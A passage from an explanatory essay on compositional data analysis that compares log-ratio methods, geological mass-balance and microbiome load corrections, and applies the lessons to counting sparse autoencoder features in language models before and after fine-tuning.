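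| Pseudocount of 0.1 | 41 times higher | −0.93 |
| Pseudocount of 0.01 | 401 times higher | −1.50 |
| Pull towards an equal split | 4.4 times higher | −0.37 |

Weapons features become more common relative to code in every row, but the size of the increase depends mainly on the value that replaces the zero. A worse problem is that code's centred log-ratio falls by between 0.37 and 1.50 even though its count and share do not change, only because the nearly empty weapons category has shifted the average. For a category this rare, the raw counts of 0 and 4 in 1,000 are more useful than any of the factors in the table.

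More text solves the problem if the zero was due to chance. If a text a hundred times as long contained 20 weapons activations before training and 400 after, a pseudocount of 1 would give a 19-fold increase and a pseudocount of 0.01 would give a 20-fold increase. Unequal amounts of text can also create a difference by themselves. Greenacre and colleagues cite a study of genetic data in which the number of zeros depended on the sample's total count, and this affected the results. A short test text will likewise tend to have more empty categories than a long one, even for the same model.

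### Adding features into categories

A feature category is a sum over many features, which Aitchison called an amalgamation. The obvious way to compare two categories is to add up each one and take the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\ln \frac{\sum_{i \in R} x_i}{\sum_{j \in S} x_j}$$

A balance instead uses the geometric mean of each category's members, which can move in the opposite direction. In outcome A, the 30 active code features before training and the 32 after it might consist of three groups:

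| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 24 | 30 |
| Database queries | 4 | 1.5 |
| Search patterns | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 30 | 32 |
| Geometric mean | 5.8 | 2.8 |

"Other", treated as a single part, fell from 50 to 48. Relative to it, the sum of the code groups rose by 11% and their geometric mean fell by 49%. Both results are correct, because code features as a whole fired slightly more often while two of the three kinds fired much less. A researcher should use the sum to measure how much of the model's activity concerns code, and the geometric mean to see what happened to a typical group, though the smallest groups strongly influence the geometric mean. On a log scale, the drop in search patterns from 2 to 0.5 is about six times as large as the growth of Python from 24 to 30. Greenacre and Grunsky (2021), in *A comparison of isometric and amalgamation logratio balances in compositional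 data analysis*, object to balances for this reason and recommend ratios of sums for comparing groups.

The same confusion occurs in health research. In *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, Greenacre and Erb (2026) criticise a study that compared sitting time with the geometric mean of light and vigorous activity. Someone who switches from 30 minutes of each to 58 minutes of light and 2 minutes of vigorous activity is still active for an hour, but the geometric mean falls from 30 minutes to 11.

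Some log-ratio specialists avoid sums because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms, so ratios of sums fall outside the linear algebra that connects the other log-ratios. Greenacre and colleagues quote a textbook that rejects amalgamation, or summing parts, as incompatible with its techniques. They consider that rejection unscientific, since chemists, for instance, routinely compare the total of all saturated fatty acids with the total of another group. Summing also helps with zeros, because a part equal to zero can be added to a larger group.

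Coherence keeps a ratio unchanged when someone removes other categories, but not when someone moves features between the two categories in the ratio. Suppose that, in outcome A, 10 of the 30 active code features before training and 14 of the 32 after it respond to comments in code. A labeller who counts these as ordinary prose would put them in "other", with no change in the model's activity. Code would then go from 20 to 18 features and "other" from 60 to 62, so code would fall by 13% relative to "other" instead of rising by 11%, as it did under the original labels.

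### How strict the rules need to be

Statisticians disagree about which of these rules an analysis must follow. Several specialists in balances hold that it must preserve the Aitchison distance exactly, which additive log-ratios don't do. Centred log-ratios preserve the distance, but one of them is always redundant because they sum to zero. Balances preserve it without redundancy, and Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández recommend them because the results don't depend on which set of balances the researcher chooses.

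Aitchison himself rejected the requirement that distances be preserved exactly. In a 2008 keynote, *The single principle of compositional data analysis, continuing fallacies, confusions and misunderstandings*, he wanted statisticians to treat some principles as "inviolate", but this was not one of them. In a passage that Greenacre and colleagues quote, he imagines a urologist who knows the four components of a patient's kidney stone and wants to predict whether the patient will have another. An analyst tells the urologist to examine three balances, and the urologist sensibly asks why those three. The number of possible sets of balances grows quickly with the number of components, and seven categories, as in Chopra's study, allow 10,395 sets.

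Greenacre and colleagues think that coherence and the preservation of distance need only hold approximately. In the soil survey, 51 additive log-ratios with aluminium as the reference reproduce the distances between samples almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two arrangements of points. They also tried taking the square root of each share and then rescaling it, which, unlike taking logarithms, works when a share is zero. With this method, the results for the nine rare earth elements were almost the same whether computed from the full set of elements or from those nine alone, with a correlation of 0.998.

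However, the soil survey has 52 parts, and the single-cell data, where the agreement was even closer, have thousands. Small breakdowns with one dominant change are a harder case. In the persona example, the reversal remains after taking square roots. Code's share of the summed square roots falls from 32% to 26% with all three categories, but rises from 44% to 45% without persona.

The statisticians Scealy and Welsh made a more basic objection in 2014. According to Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández, Scealy and Welsh think Aitchison designed his principles to exclude every method but his own. *A new class of α-transformations for the spatial analysis of Compositional Data* (2021) cites them for the view that the choice of method should depend at least partly on the data. In earlier work, Scealy and Welsh used square roots in another way. The squares of the proportions' square roots sum to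 1, so each composition becomes a point on a sphere, and standard methods for directions in space apply.

Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández reply that coherence follows from the premise that only ratios matter, because the ratio of two parts is the same in the full composition and in any subset that contains both. They add that the usual probability distributions on a sphere also cover regions where parts would be negative, and that the spherical method can give different results for a subset and for the whole. They concede that log-ratios can't handle zeros directly.

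This defence is convincing once a researcher has decided that only ratios matter, but it doesn't justify that decision. Neither log-ratios nor points on a sphere are enough to show whether training weakened a model's code features, because that is a question about an amount.

Greenacre and Erb argue that log-ratios are optional when a composition is complete, meaning that it includes every relevant part. Their main example is the 24 hours of a day. They say that in such cases coherence doesn't matter, because nobody is interested in a subset, and negative correlations between shares are real trade-offs.

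Their two case studies don't clearly favour either approach. In the first, they used a British survey of how people spend their time to estimate how self-rated health, on a four-point scale, differs when an hour of sleep is replaced by an hour of work. The model with hours gave an increase of 0.065 points and the model with log-ratios gave 0.034, and the log-ratio model fitted slightly better. In the second, they predicted the habitat of 74 fish from their stomach contents. The model with shares fitted better than the model with log-ratios, but each misclassified five fish.

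A feature breakdown that includes an "other" category is complete in this sense, because every active feature falls into some category. Its total can still change, just as some of the fish had fuller stomachs than others. Greenacre and Erb used shares there because the biologist wanted to know which prey the fish selected, not how much they ate. They advise researchers to consider whether the total matters to their question. Including an "other" category resolves the objection about missing categories, but code's share still doesn't measure code activity.

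When the total is known, Greenacre and Erb suggest putting it back into the composition as an extra part. For a sparse autoencoder, the inactive features can serve as that part, so that the parts always sum to the width of the dictionary. If the dictionary in the persona example has 16,384 features, an average of 16,284 are inactive on each token before training, 16,224 after training in outcome A and 16,344 in outcome B. The ratio of active code features to inactive features rises by 7% in A and falls by 73% in B, almost the same as the changes in the number of active code features.

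## Recovering gains and losses in rocks and microbiomes

A researcher with a sparse autoencoder can count its active features, so the total is usually available. Geologists rarely have the original total. They can analyse a weathered granite, but they don't know how much it weighed before rain began to dissolve it. Microbiologists who sequence the DNA in a stool sample learn each species' share but not how many bacteria there were. To recover amounts, both have to add to the shares either a measurement of the total or an assumption about it.

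### An element that stays put

Geologists usually assume that one element neither entered nor left the rock. Titanium and zirconium are common choices because they occur mostly in minerals that barely dissolve. If water removes half of a rock's mass but none of its titanium, the concentration of titanium doubles. A geologist who finds that the concentration has doubled can infer that the rock has lost half its mass.

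The same reasoning gives the gain or loss of every other element. If $C$ is a concentration, $j$ the element of interest and $i$ the immobile reference, the *mass transfer coefficient* is

$$\tau_j = \frac{C_{j,\text{altered}} / C_{j,\text{parent}}}{C_{i,\text{altered}} / C_{i,\text{parent}}} - 1$$

where "parent" means the fresh rock. A value of 0 means that the amount of the element stayed the same, −1 that all of it left, and +0.5 that the rock gained half as much again. The arithmetic is that of the additive log-ratio, since $\ln(1+\tau_j)$ is the change in $\ln(C_j/C_i)$. Only the claim that element $i$ stayed put turns this relative change into a change in amount.

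The table applies the formula to an invented granite, with concentrations as percentages by weight. The last three columns give the change in amount under three assumptions.

| | Fresh | Weathered | All titanium stayed | All aluminium stayed | A quarter of the titanium left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silica | 70.0% | 63.0% | −55% | −44% | −66% |
| Aluminium oxide | 15.0% | 24.0% | −20% | 0 | −40% |
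| Calcium, sodium and potassium oxides | 10.0% | 2.0% | −90% | −88% | −93% |
| Iron oxide | 4.6% | 10.2% | +11% | +39% | −17% |
| Titanium oxide | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0 | +25% | −25% |
| Whole rock | 100% | 100% | −50% | −38% | −63% |

For silica, with titanium as the reference, the calculation is (63/70)/(0.8/0.4) − 1 = −0.55. The rock lost more than half of its silica, although silica's share fell by only seven percentage points. Aluminium's share rose from 15% to 24% even though the rock lost a fifth of its aluminium, and iron's share more than doubled when the amount of iron rose by only 11%.

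These estimates assume that the rock neither gained nor lost titanium. If the amount of titanium changed by a fraction $m$, the true change in element $j$ is $(1+\tau_j)(1+m) - 1$. If a quarter of the titanium was lost, $m$ is −0.25 and the small apparent gain in iron becomes a loss of 17%, so that gain is unreliable. The error is the same for every element on a log scale, so it doesn't affect how the elements rank from largest loss to largest gain. Large changes are also hard to attribute to a change in titanium. For the granite to have kept its calcium, sodium and potassium, the weathered rock would need ten times as much titanium as the fresh rock, which is implausible.

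### Checking the reference

The method grew out of work on metasomatism, in which hot fluids passing through a rock change its composition. Gresens (1967), in *Composition-volume relationships of metasomatism*, wrote the gain or loss of a component, in grams per 100 grams of original rock, as

$$\Delta m_j = 100\left(f_v\,\frac{\rho_{\text{altered}}}{\rho_{\text{parent}}}\,C_{j,\text{altered}} - C_{j,\text{parent}}\right)$$

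where $\rho$ is density, $f_v$ is the volume of the altered rock divided by its original volume, and the concentrations are fractions of weight. A laboratory can measure everything here except $f_v$. Geologists can assume that the volume stayed constant, or they can look for a value of $f_v$ at which several elements show no gain or loss at once and take those elements to be the immobile ones.

*The isocon diagram* (Grant, 1986) made that search easy to do by eye. Each element is plotted as a point, with its concentration in the fresh rock on the horizontal axis and its concentration in the altered rock on the vertical axis. Immobile elements lie on a straight line through the origin, the isocon, whose slope is the original mass divided by the new mass. For the granite, with titanium immobile, the slope is 2. Iron lies above the line because the rock gained some, and silica, aluminium and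 the soluble oxides lie below it because the rock lost some of each. Treating the percentages as amounts is equivalent to drawing the line with slope 1, which assumes that the rock lost no mass.

A straight line through titanium, zirconium and a few other resistant elements is better evidence that they kept their mass than a single point would be. It isn't proof, because elements that had all lost a quarter of their mass would lie on an equally straight line.

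Evidence of another kind can help. Brimhall and Dietrich (1987), in *Constitutive mass balance relations between chemical composition, volume, density, porosity, and strain in metasomatic hydrochemical systems*, linked the chemistry to the change in volume, or strain:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\rho_{\text{parent}}\,C_{i,\text{parent}}}{\rho_{\text{altered}}\,C_{i,\text{altered}}} - 1$$

Suppose the granite's density fell from 2.7 to 1.35 grams per cubic centimetre. If the titanium stayed, the strain is zero, and the rock lost half its mass while keeping its volume. If a quarter of the titanium left, the rock must have shrunk by a quarter. That the titanium stayed is still an assumption, but a geologist can check it by looking for signs of shrinkage in the field. Old quartz veins that still run straight through the soft weathered rock would be evidence against a collapse.

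Some settings rule out a reference in advance. In the sandstone example of Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues, zirconium would be an unreliable reference for working out what happened to the quartz and feldspar. Running water sorts grains by density, and the zirconium is in dense grains of zircon, so a river can enrich or deplete sand in zirconium without dissolving any grains.

### Why sequencing reads don't count microbes

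Most microbiome studies identify bacteria by their DNA. A laboratory extracts the DNA from a sample, often copies one marker gene many times, and loads some of the copies into a sequencing machine. The machine returns a list of short sequences called reads, and software assigns each read to a species or a broader group.

The number of reads depends on the machine and the preparation. Gloor and colleagues compare the machine to a fixed number of slots, which fill up whether the sample held many bacteria or few. The preparation also evens out the samples. For the saliva study in *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames* (2019), Morton, Marotz and colleagues pooled 240 nanograms of copied DNA from each sample, regardless of how many bacteria the saliva had held.

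Read totals still vary considerably for technical reasons. Su, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *TestNet*, analysed a data set in which 76 samples from the same part of the body gave between 12,601 and 353,656 reads each. More reads make the shares more precise, as Gloor and colleagues explain, but they don't show how many bacteria were present.

Wong, Wu and Gloor (2016), in *Expanding the UniFrac Toolbox*, describe how this could mislead doctors. An earlier study of bacterial vaginosis, a disturbance of the vaginal bacteria, used quantitative PCR, which estimates the amount of a chosen piece of DNA. *Prevotella* was more abundant in women with an intermediate condition than in healthy women, and more abundant still in women with vaginosis, while the amount of *Lactobacillus iners* was about the same in all three groups. Wong and colleagues argue that if the researchers had only sequenced the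 samples, *L. iners* would have seemed to decline. They infer this fall in its share rather than measuring it, but the inference should hold if the total rose, and they note that the DNA concentration in such samples can differ tenfold between women with and without the condition.

### Counting the cells

The direct remedy is to measure the total. *Gut microbiota density influences host physiology* lists several ways to measure it, including growing colonies on a plate, adding a known quantity of foreign DNA, quantitative PCR, and flow cytometry, in which cells pass one by one through a laser beam.

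In *Quantitative microbiome profiling links gut community variation to microbial load*, Vandeputte, Kathagen and colleagues (2017) used flow cytometry to measure microbial load, the number of microbial cells per gram of stool. They took several portions of each frozen stool sample, counted the cells in some and sequenced others. They then discarded reads at random so that each community was sampled equally thoroughly, and multiplied the result by the cell counts. Microbial load differed up to tenfold among healthy people. *Count your blessings*, a lab member's account of the project, gives a fiftyfold range when patients are included.

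Counts changed some of the conclusions drawn from shares. Vandeputte and colleagues found no trade-off between the amounts of *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella*. They attributed the apparent competition between the two to the use of shares, where people with a large share of *Bacteroides* tend to have a small share of *Prevotella*.

Vandeputte and colleagues also compared 29 patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, with 66 healthy people. They identify total microbial load as a key driver of the differences they saw in the patients. *Bacteroides* seems to increase in Crohn's disease when measured as a share of gut microbes. *Methods in Nutrition & Gut Microbiome Research*, which reports a 2022 talk by Vandeputte, attributes the increase to a fall in the total load. This is outcome B of the persona example, where one part gains share mainly because the others shrank.

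Not every disease comes with a difference in microbial load. *Microbiome confounders and quantitative profiling challenge predicted microbial targets in colorectal cancer* reports on 589 people who were either free of bowel cancer or at different stages of developing it, and cell counts showed no difference in load between the groups. Stool moisture explained more of the variation in microbes than any other factor the researchers examined, though only 2.8%. When the average load is the same in each group, a difference in shares is much closer to a difference in amounts.

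### Reference frames

Researchers can also use cell counts to test methods that don't require them. Morton and colleagues asked nine volunteers to let saliva run into a tube for exactly five minutes, both before and after brushing their teeth. Because the collection time was fixed, the cell count reflected the total number of bacteria in the mouth and not just their concentration. Brushing lowered the count, as expected.

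The researchers then tested each group of bacteria for a change, first using shares and then using estimated amounts. The table shows their results for *Actinomyces*, which attaches to the tooth, and *Haemophilus*, which lives at the outer edge of the bacterial film. The *t*-statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, so values far from zero are strong evidence of a change.

| | In shares | In amounts |
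|---|---|---|
| *Actinomyces* | Rose (*t* = 3.74) | No significant change |
| *Haemophilus* | Fell (*t* = −3.67) | Fell (*t* = −2.16) |
| Ratio of *Actinomyces* to *Haemophilus* | Rose (*t* = 5.29) | Rose (*t* = 5.29) |

The share of *Actinomyces* rose because brushing removed more of the other bacteria, not because *Actinomyces* grew. Across all groups of bacteria, the rank correlation between results from shares and results from amounts was only 0.53 for *t*-statistics and 0.09 for *p*-values. When Morton and colleagues first divided each group's abundance by that of *Actinomyces*, the two analyses agreed perfectly. The total cancels out of any ratio, so this agreement was guaranteed and isn't evidence that *Actinomyces* was a good choice.

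Morton and colleagues call the denominator of such a ratio a *reference frame*, by analogy with physics, where a train's speed depends on whether the observer is on the platform or in another train. They also propose postponing the choice of reference by ranking microbes by their change in share. This gives the same order as ranking them by change in amount, because the total affects every microbe's log change equally. In the persona example, the order is persona, code, other in both outcome A and outcome B. The order of elements was similarly unaffected by a bad titanium reference. In both cases, the ranking doesn't show which items grew. The microbe at the top may have grown or may only have shrunk least, as *Actinomyces* did.

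A researcher who wants to test a particular microbe has to pick a denominator. With $N$ microbes there are about $2^N$ possible sets, and Morton and colleagues say that nobody knows what properties the best one should have. They prefer a microbe that occurs in most samples and that they have reason to think is stable.

Morton and colleagues tried this on published data from 20 people with atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. The original study had found no significant change in the share of *Malassezia*, a skin yeast. Relative to the bacterium *Propionibacterium acnes*, however, the species *M. globosa* was more common on inflamed skin than on recovered skin (*p* = 0.0004), and a second data set gave the same result. They treat this as a change in the yeast that shares had hidden. But the ratio would also rise if inflammation had killed *P. acnes* without affecting the yeast. Their best evidence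 that the yeast itself increased is an older report that *M. globosa* was easier to grow from inflamed skin.

### Microbial load as a confounder

Cell counts are expensive, and most published studies have none. In *Fecal microbial load is a major determinant of gut microbiome variation*, Nishijima, Stankevic and colleagues (2025) tried to predict microbial load from the shares. They trained a machine-learning model on each of two groups, of 1,894 and 1,812 people, with both sequences and cell counts. Each model's predictions for the other group had a correlation of 0.56 with the measured load. They then applied a model to 34,539 samples from around the world.

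There were enough data to compare patients (13,200) with controls (18,511) for 26 diseases. Predicted load differed in 14 of them. It was 17% lower on average in nine, including Crohn's disease and other conditions that often cause diarrhoea, and 8% higher on average in five, including chronic constipation. This is probably because bacteria multiply as stool moves along the gut, so there are fewer of them when it moves faster.

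Nishijima and colleagues then tested which species differ between patients and controls, with and without adjusting for predicted load. In the seven diseases where the adjustment mattered most, 24% to 75% of the significant species stopped being significant, 48% on average. If that is right, many supposed disease markers actually indicate diarrhoea.

Adjusting for load can also remove too much. *Faecalibacterium prausnitzii*, one of the species that often lost significance, is known to reduce inflammation, and inflammation speeds up movement through the gut. Losing the species might therefore be a cause of the low load. If so, adjusting for load hides part of how the disease works. Nishijima and colleagues raise this possibility but do not resolve it.

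A more basic difficulty is that a load predicted from shares contains no information about the individual sample beyond the shares themselves. The prediction also relies on a pattern learned from other people, which is useful only if it holds for new ones. To test such predictions, Konnaris, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Modeling Outperforms Machine Learning for Microbiome Data Analysis*, collected 35 studies with measured loads and more than 15,000 samples. The models explained about 30% of the variation in load on the original test data. On 31 other studies they explained none on average, and in over half of the data sets, always guessing the average load would have been more accurate. Restricting the comparison to the human gut didn't help. None of the 31 studies contained all the microbes that the models expected, and the software counted the missing ones as zeros without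 warning.

Konnaris and colleagues belong to a group that develops a rival method, but the failure they found is large, and they reproduced the original correlations, so they were evidently running the models correctly. Bowel cancer is another reason for caution, because it is among the diseases with a higher predicted load, whereas the cell counts in the study of 589 people showed no difference. Nishijima and colleagues did check the adjustment in patients with liver cirrhosis and type 2 diabetes. Adjusting for predicted load changed the significance of each species in much the same way as adjusting for measured load (correlations of 0.90 and 0.95), but those patients came from the groups that had supplied the training data. The case that load confounds disease studies is strong, since Vandeputte and colleagues made it with real counts, but the figures for individual diseases are much less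 secure.

### What each test assumes about the total

Microbiome researchers have dozens of statistical tests, called *differential-abundance tests*, for finding which microbes differ in amount between two groups of samples. When the total amount of microbes hasn't been measured, each test needs a substitute for it. The simplest is to assume that the total is equal in all samples, which is what comparing shares does.

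The program ALDEx2 first simulates many sets of shares that could have produced the observed reads, so that rare microbes get suitably uncertain values. In its original form, it then takes centred log-ratios and compares the groups. *Beyond Normalization* (Nixon, Gloor and Silverman, 2024) shows that interpreting the results as amounts assumes, with no allowance for error, that each sample's total is one divided by the geometric mean of its shares. This assumption makes the typical microbe's amount the same in every sample.

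*Analysis of compositions of microbiomes with bias correction* (Lin and Peddada, 2020) introduced ANCOM-BC, which treats the logarithm of each count as the logarithm of the true amount plus an offset for the sample. To estimate the offsets, the method assumes that most microbes don't differ between the groups, and so attributes a shift shared by the majority to sampling. These microbes serve as the reference, as an immobile element such as titanium does in geology. The method has the same weakness as the isocon, because it can't distinguish a real decrease shared by most microbes from no change in them.

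Morton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in ALDEx2 and ANCOM, the forerunner of ANCOM-BC. In simulated data where the average microbe declined, both programs classified microbes that had declined along with the average as unchanged. In the toothbrushing samples, ALDEx2 found no changes, although the bacteria had decreased. ANCOM flagged several groups, including *Veillonella*, whose measured amount had not changed significantly.

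Nixon, Gloor and Silverman keep the assumption about the total but attach an error to it. For sample $n$, with shares $p_n$ and total $T_n$, one such *scale model* is

$$\ln T_n = -\ln g(p_n) + \epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n \sim N(0, \gamma^2)$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean and $\gamma$ sets how wrong the assumption might be. The updated ALDEx2 simulates a set of shares, draws a total from the scale model, multiplies the two to get amounts, and repeats this many times. A microbe counts as changed only if it changes across the plausible totals. With $\gamma = 0$ the program behaves as before. Researchers who know more can put in a better model, such as a cell count with its measurement error.

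The persona example shows how much depends on the assumption. Before training, 100 features were active per token, 30 of them for code. After training, code's share was 20%.

| Assumption | Total after training | Change in code |
|---|---|---|
| The total stayed the same | 100 | −33% |
| The geometric mean of the three categories stayed the same (original ALDEx2) | 100 | −33% |
| Most categories stayed the same (the idea behind ANCOM-BC) | About 158 | +5% |
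| The total changed by a factor of between 0.26 and 3.89 (a scale model) | 26 to 389 | −83% to +159% |
| Measured total, outcome A | 160 | +7% |
| Measured total, outcome B | 40 | −73% |

The third row's calculation takes code and "other" as the majority and holds their geometric mean constant. Its result is close to the truth in outcome A but badly wrong in outcome B. The first two assumptions are wrong in both. The scale model's range, which Konnaris and colleagues use as a 95% interval for microbial load, covers both outcomes, but it doesn't show whether code increased or decreased, which the shares alone can't determine either.

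Fixed assumptions about the total do more harm in large samples. Nixon, Gloor and Silverman simulated an antibiotic that reduced 4 of 20 microbes and did not affect the other 16. With enough samples, over 75% of the microbes that standard programs reported as changed had not changed. More data shrinks the random error but not the error in the assumed total, so the programs report wrong results with increasing statistical confidence. Allowing even a little uncertainty about the total ($\gamma$ above 0.07) sharply reduced false positives, and the real changes were still detectable.

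A laboratory experiment in which the true differences were known gave a similar result. Researchers exposed cells carrying 1,600 variants of a gene to a toxin, and only 27 of the variants helped the cells grow. With ten samples, a popular program called DESeq2 reported about 1,500 variants as different. ALDEx2 with the recommended $\gamma$ of 0.5 found about as many of the true variants as other programs did, with a fraction of the false positives. With a deliberately excessive $\gamma$ of 5, it reported no false positives and still found five of the true variants.

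Grouping microbes or genes doesn't avoid the assumption. McGovern, Nixon and Silverman (2023), in *Addressing erroneous scale assumptions in microbe and gene set enrichment analysis*, found that common tests of whole sets rely on the same unstated assumptions about the total. These sets are the closest biological equivalent of feature categories.

An analysis can miss differences even when the total has been measured. When Nixon, Gloor and Silverman reanalysed the Crohn's data using a scale model that included the cell counts, they found differences in three groups of bacteria that the original method had missed. They suspect that the original method lost statistical power by discarding reads.

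### Do the careful methods win?

In practice, methods for detecting which microbes differ between groups often disagree. Nearing, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Microbiome differential abundance methods produce different results across 38 datasets*, ran 14 methods on the same 38 two-group comparisons. After they removed rare microbes, the average proportion identified as significant ranged from 3.8% to 32.5%, depending on the method. ALDEx2 and a version of ANCOM were the most consistent and agreed best with the other methods. But the true differences in these datasets were unknown, and methods can agree because they make the same mistake about the total.

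In *A realistic benchmark for differential abundance testing and confounder adjustment in human microbiome studies*, Wirbel, Essex and colleagues (2024) took real samples and altered selected microbes in one group, so they knew which changes a method should find. Of the 19 methods tested, only a few controlled false discoveries and still found a good number of the changes. Most of these were old and simple, including the *t*-test, linear models and the Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks. The others were limma, a program from gene research, and a fast version of ANCOM. Many specialised methods did worse than a textbook test on suitably prepared proportions.

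In *Elementary methods provide more replicable results in microbial differential abundance analysis*, Pelto, Auranen and colleagues (2025) judged methods by how well their findings replicated. They randomly split each data set from 53 studies in half and checked whether findings in one half held up in the other. They also compared separate studies of the same condition. Simple tests on shares again gave the best mix of consistency and sensitivity, and tests that used only whether each microbe was present did about as well.

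These results are consistent with the arithmetic of closure. If patients with Crohn's disease have a low microbial load in every study, a rise in the share of *Bacteroides* will replicate but still be a poor guide to its amount. Wirbel and colleagues altered a modest number of microbes in real samples, which need not change the total much. When the total barely changes, changes in share closely match changes in amount. The two benchmarks do show that elaborate corrections can add their own errors, through the handling of zeros or noise, and that these errors can be larger than the one the corrections were meant to remove.

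The benchmark by Konnaris and colleagues comes closest to testing amounts, because it uses 30 data sets with measured loads. Six widely used programs, including DESeq2 and ANCOM-BC2, had a typical error rate of 75% or more. ALDEx3, the group's successor to ALDEx2, had a median false discovery rate of about 9% in the studies that sequenced a single marker gene when it assumed equal totals. Replacing that assumption with machine-learning predictions of load did not improve the results. The scale model did best overall. Since ALDEx3 did much better than the specialised programs even when it assumed equal totals, much of their error probably had little to do with the total.

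*Explicit Scale Simulation for analysis of RNA-sequencing count data with ALDEx2* says that any of the usual methods gives a reasonable analysis when the totals are similar, but that all of them fail when the totals are not. A user can't tell from the output which case applies. Gut researchers have to count cells to find out, and most don't. Dos Santos and Gloor (2026), in *Incorporating Scale Uncertainty into Differential Expression Analyses Using ALDEx2*, therefore recommend scale models for the many studies in which nobody measured the total.

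## Totals set by the measuring procedure

Unlike the number of reads from a sequencing machine, the number of features that fire on a token can depend on the model being studied. When it does, closure (losing the total by converting counts to shares) is a choice, and publishing L0, the average number of features that fire per token, alongside the shares would restore the total.

Some procedures, however, fix the total number of features in advance. A researcher who keeps the 100 strongest features on every token will count 100 features per token, whatever training did to the model. The category counts must then add up to a fixed total, just as the shares must, so publishing the counts adds no information beyond the shares.

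### Fixed counts and thresholds

A TopK autoencoder fixes the total on every single token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of this type on OpenAI models, including GPT-4. Only the $k$ largest of the encoder's outputs, one per feature, survive. If $a_{it}$ is 1 when feature $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 otherwise, the feature's firing rate over $N$ tokens is $r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t a_{it}$. Adding up the firing rates of all features gives

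$$\sum_i r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \sum_i a_{it} = k$$

The firing rates sum to $k$ for every text and every model, so one rate can rise only if others fall. The sum could be lower if fewer than $k$ outputs were positive, but Gao and colleagues report that this almost never happens for reasonable values of $k$. With $k = 100$, the totals of 160 and 40 in the persona example could not occur, so the researcher would count 50 persona features, 20 code features and 30 others in both outcomes.

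The next table shows how a feature can switch off even when nothing about it has changed. It gives invented encoder outputs for four features on one token, before and after training.

| Feature | Output before | Output after | TopK with $k = 3$ | Threshold of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python syntax (code) | 5 | 5 | Stays on | Stays on |
| Indentation (code) | 3 | 3 | Switches off | Stays on |
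| Line breaks (other) | 4 | 4 | Stays on | Stays on |
| Cheerful assistant (persona) | 2 | 6 | Switches on | Switches on |
| Active features | | | 3 before, 3 after | 3 before, 4 after |

Training strengthened only the persona feature. Under TopK, it replaces the indentation feature, so the number of active code features falls from two to one. With a threshold, both code features stay active and the total number of active features rises.

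TopK dictionaries are still in use. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 14 groups of them for seven models, all with $k$ set to 50 or 100. Adding up feature strengths instead of counting features may not help either, because some researchers rescale the activations first. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation vector to the same length, so if training doubled all of a model's activations, the strengths would not change.

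A partial remedy for dictionaries already trained with TopK is to replace the TopK rule with a single threshold, which lets the number of active features vary from token to token. When Gao and colleagues did this, reconstruction was as good as with a fixed count as long as the average number of active features stayed below the $k$ used in training, and worse above it. A researcher could therefore choose a threshold that keeps the average for the original model well below $k$, and apply the same threshold to the fine-tuned model.

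*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which fixes the total only on average. During training, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest outputs across a batch of $n$ tokens. On GPT-2 Small, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest outputs kept in several batches. A researcher who applies that threshold to both the original and the fine-tuned model can see L0 change, but applying the batch rule to each model separately will give an average of $k$ for both.

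A JumpReLU autoencoder uses thresholds from the start. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, which the autoencoder learns during training. If $\pi_i$ is the encoder's output for feature $i$, the number of active features on a token is

$$\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0 = \sum_i H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Each term depends on one feature only, so a stronger persona feature can't switch off a code feature, and the total can vary.

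It may still be under pressure while the dictionary is training. For the JumpReLU dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues chose a target $L_0^\star$ and added this penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

The penalty grows when a token has too many or too few active features. It no longer constrains a dictionary that has been frozen, so the dictionary's L0 can change when a researcher applies it to a fine-tuned model. But if the researcher trains a new dictionary for the fine-tuned model with the same target L0, the penalty pushes L0 back towards its old value. Similar totals would then show that the penalty worked, but not that the model's activity stayed the same.

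With frozen dictionaries, the total moves in practice. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models for five rounds on text written by the previous round's model, and compared each with a copy trained equally long on real text. On Pythia-160M, a small research model, the gap in L0 between the two versions grew over the rounds for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries and all three widths tested. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the effects depended strongly on the layer.

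L0 can rise without the model representing more concepts. If training made every activation vector 10% longer, a feature with an output of 2.4 and a threshold of 2.5 would become active because its output would rise to about 2.6, even though the relative strengths of the concepts hadn't changed. Comparing the average length of the activation vectors before and after training would show whether this is a likely explanation.

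### Wider dictionaries

The width of a dictionary is also a total that the researcher sets. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of features among concepts. If concept $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and the loss on it is $L_i(n_i)$ when $n_i$ features represent it, the best dictionary of width $N$ minimises

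$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In the simplest case, each concept needs one feature, so a dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most common concepts. But some concepts vary continuously, like positions on a circle, and adding features that each cover a smaller arc can keep improving the fit. In a simulation with one very common concept of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. In some of their toy examples, extra features soon stopped helping.

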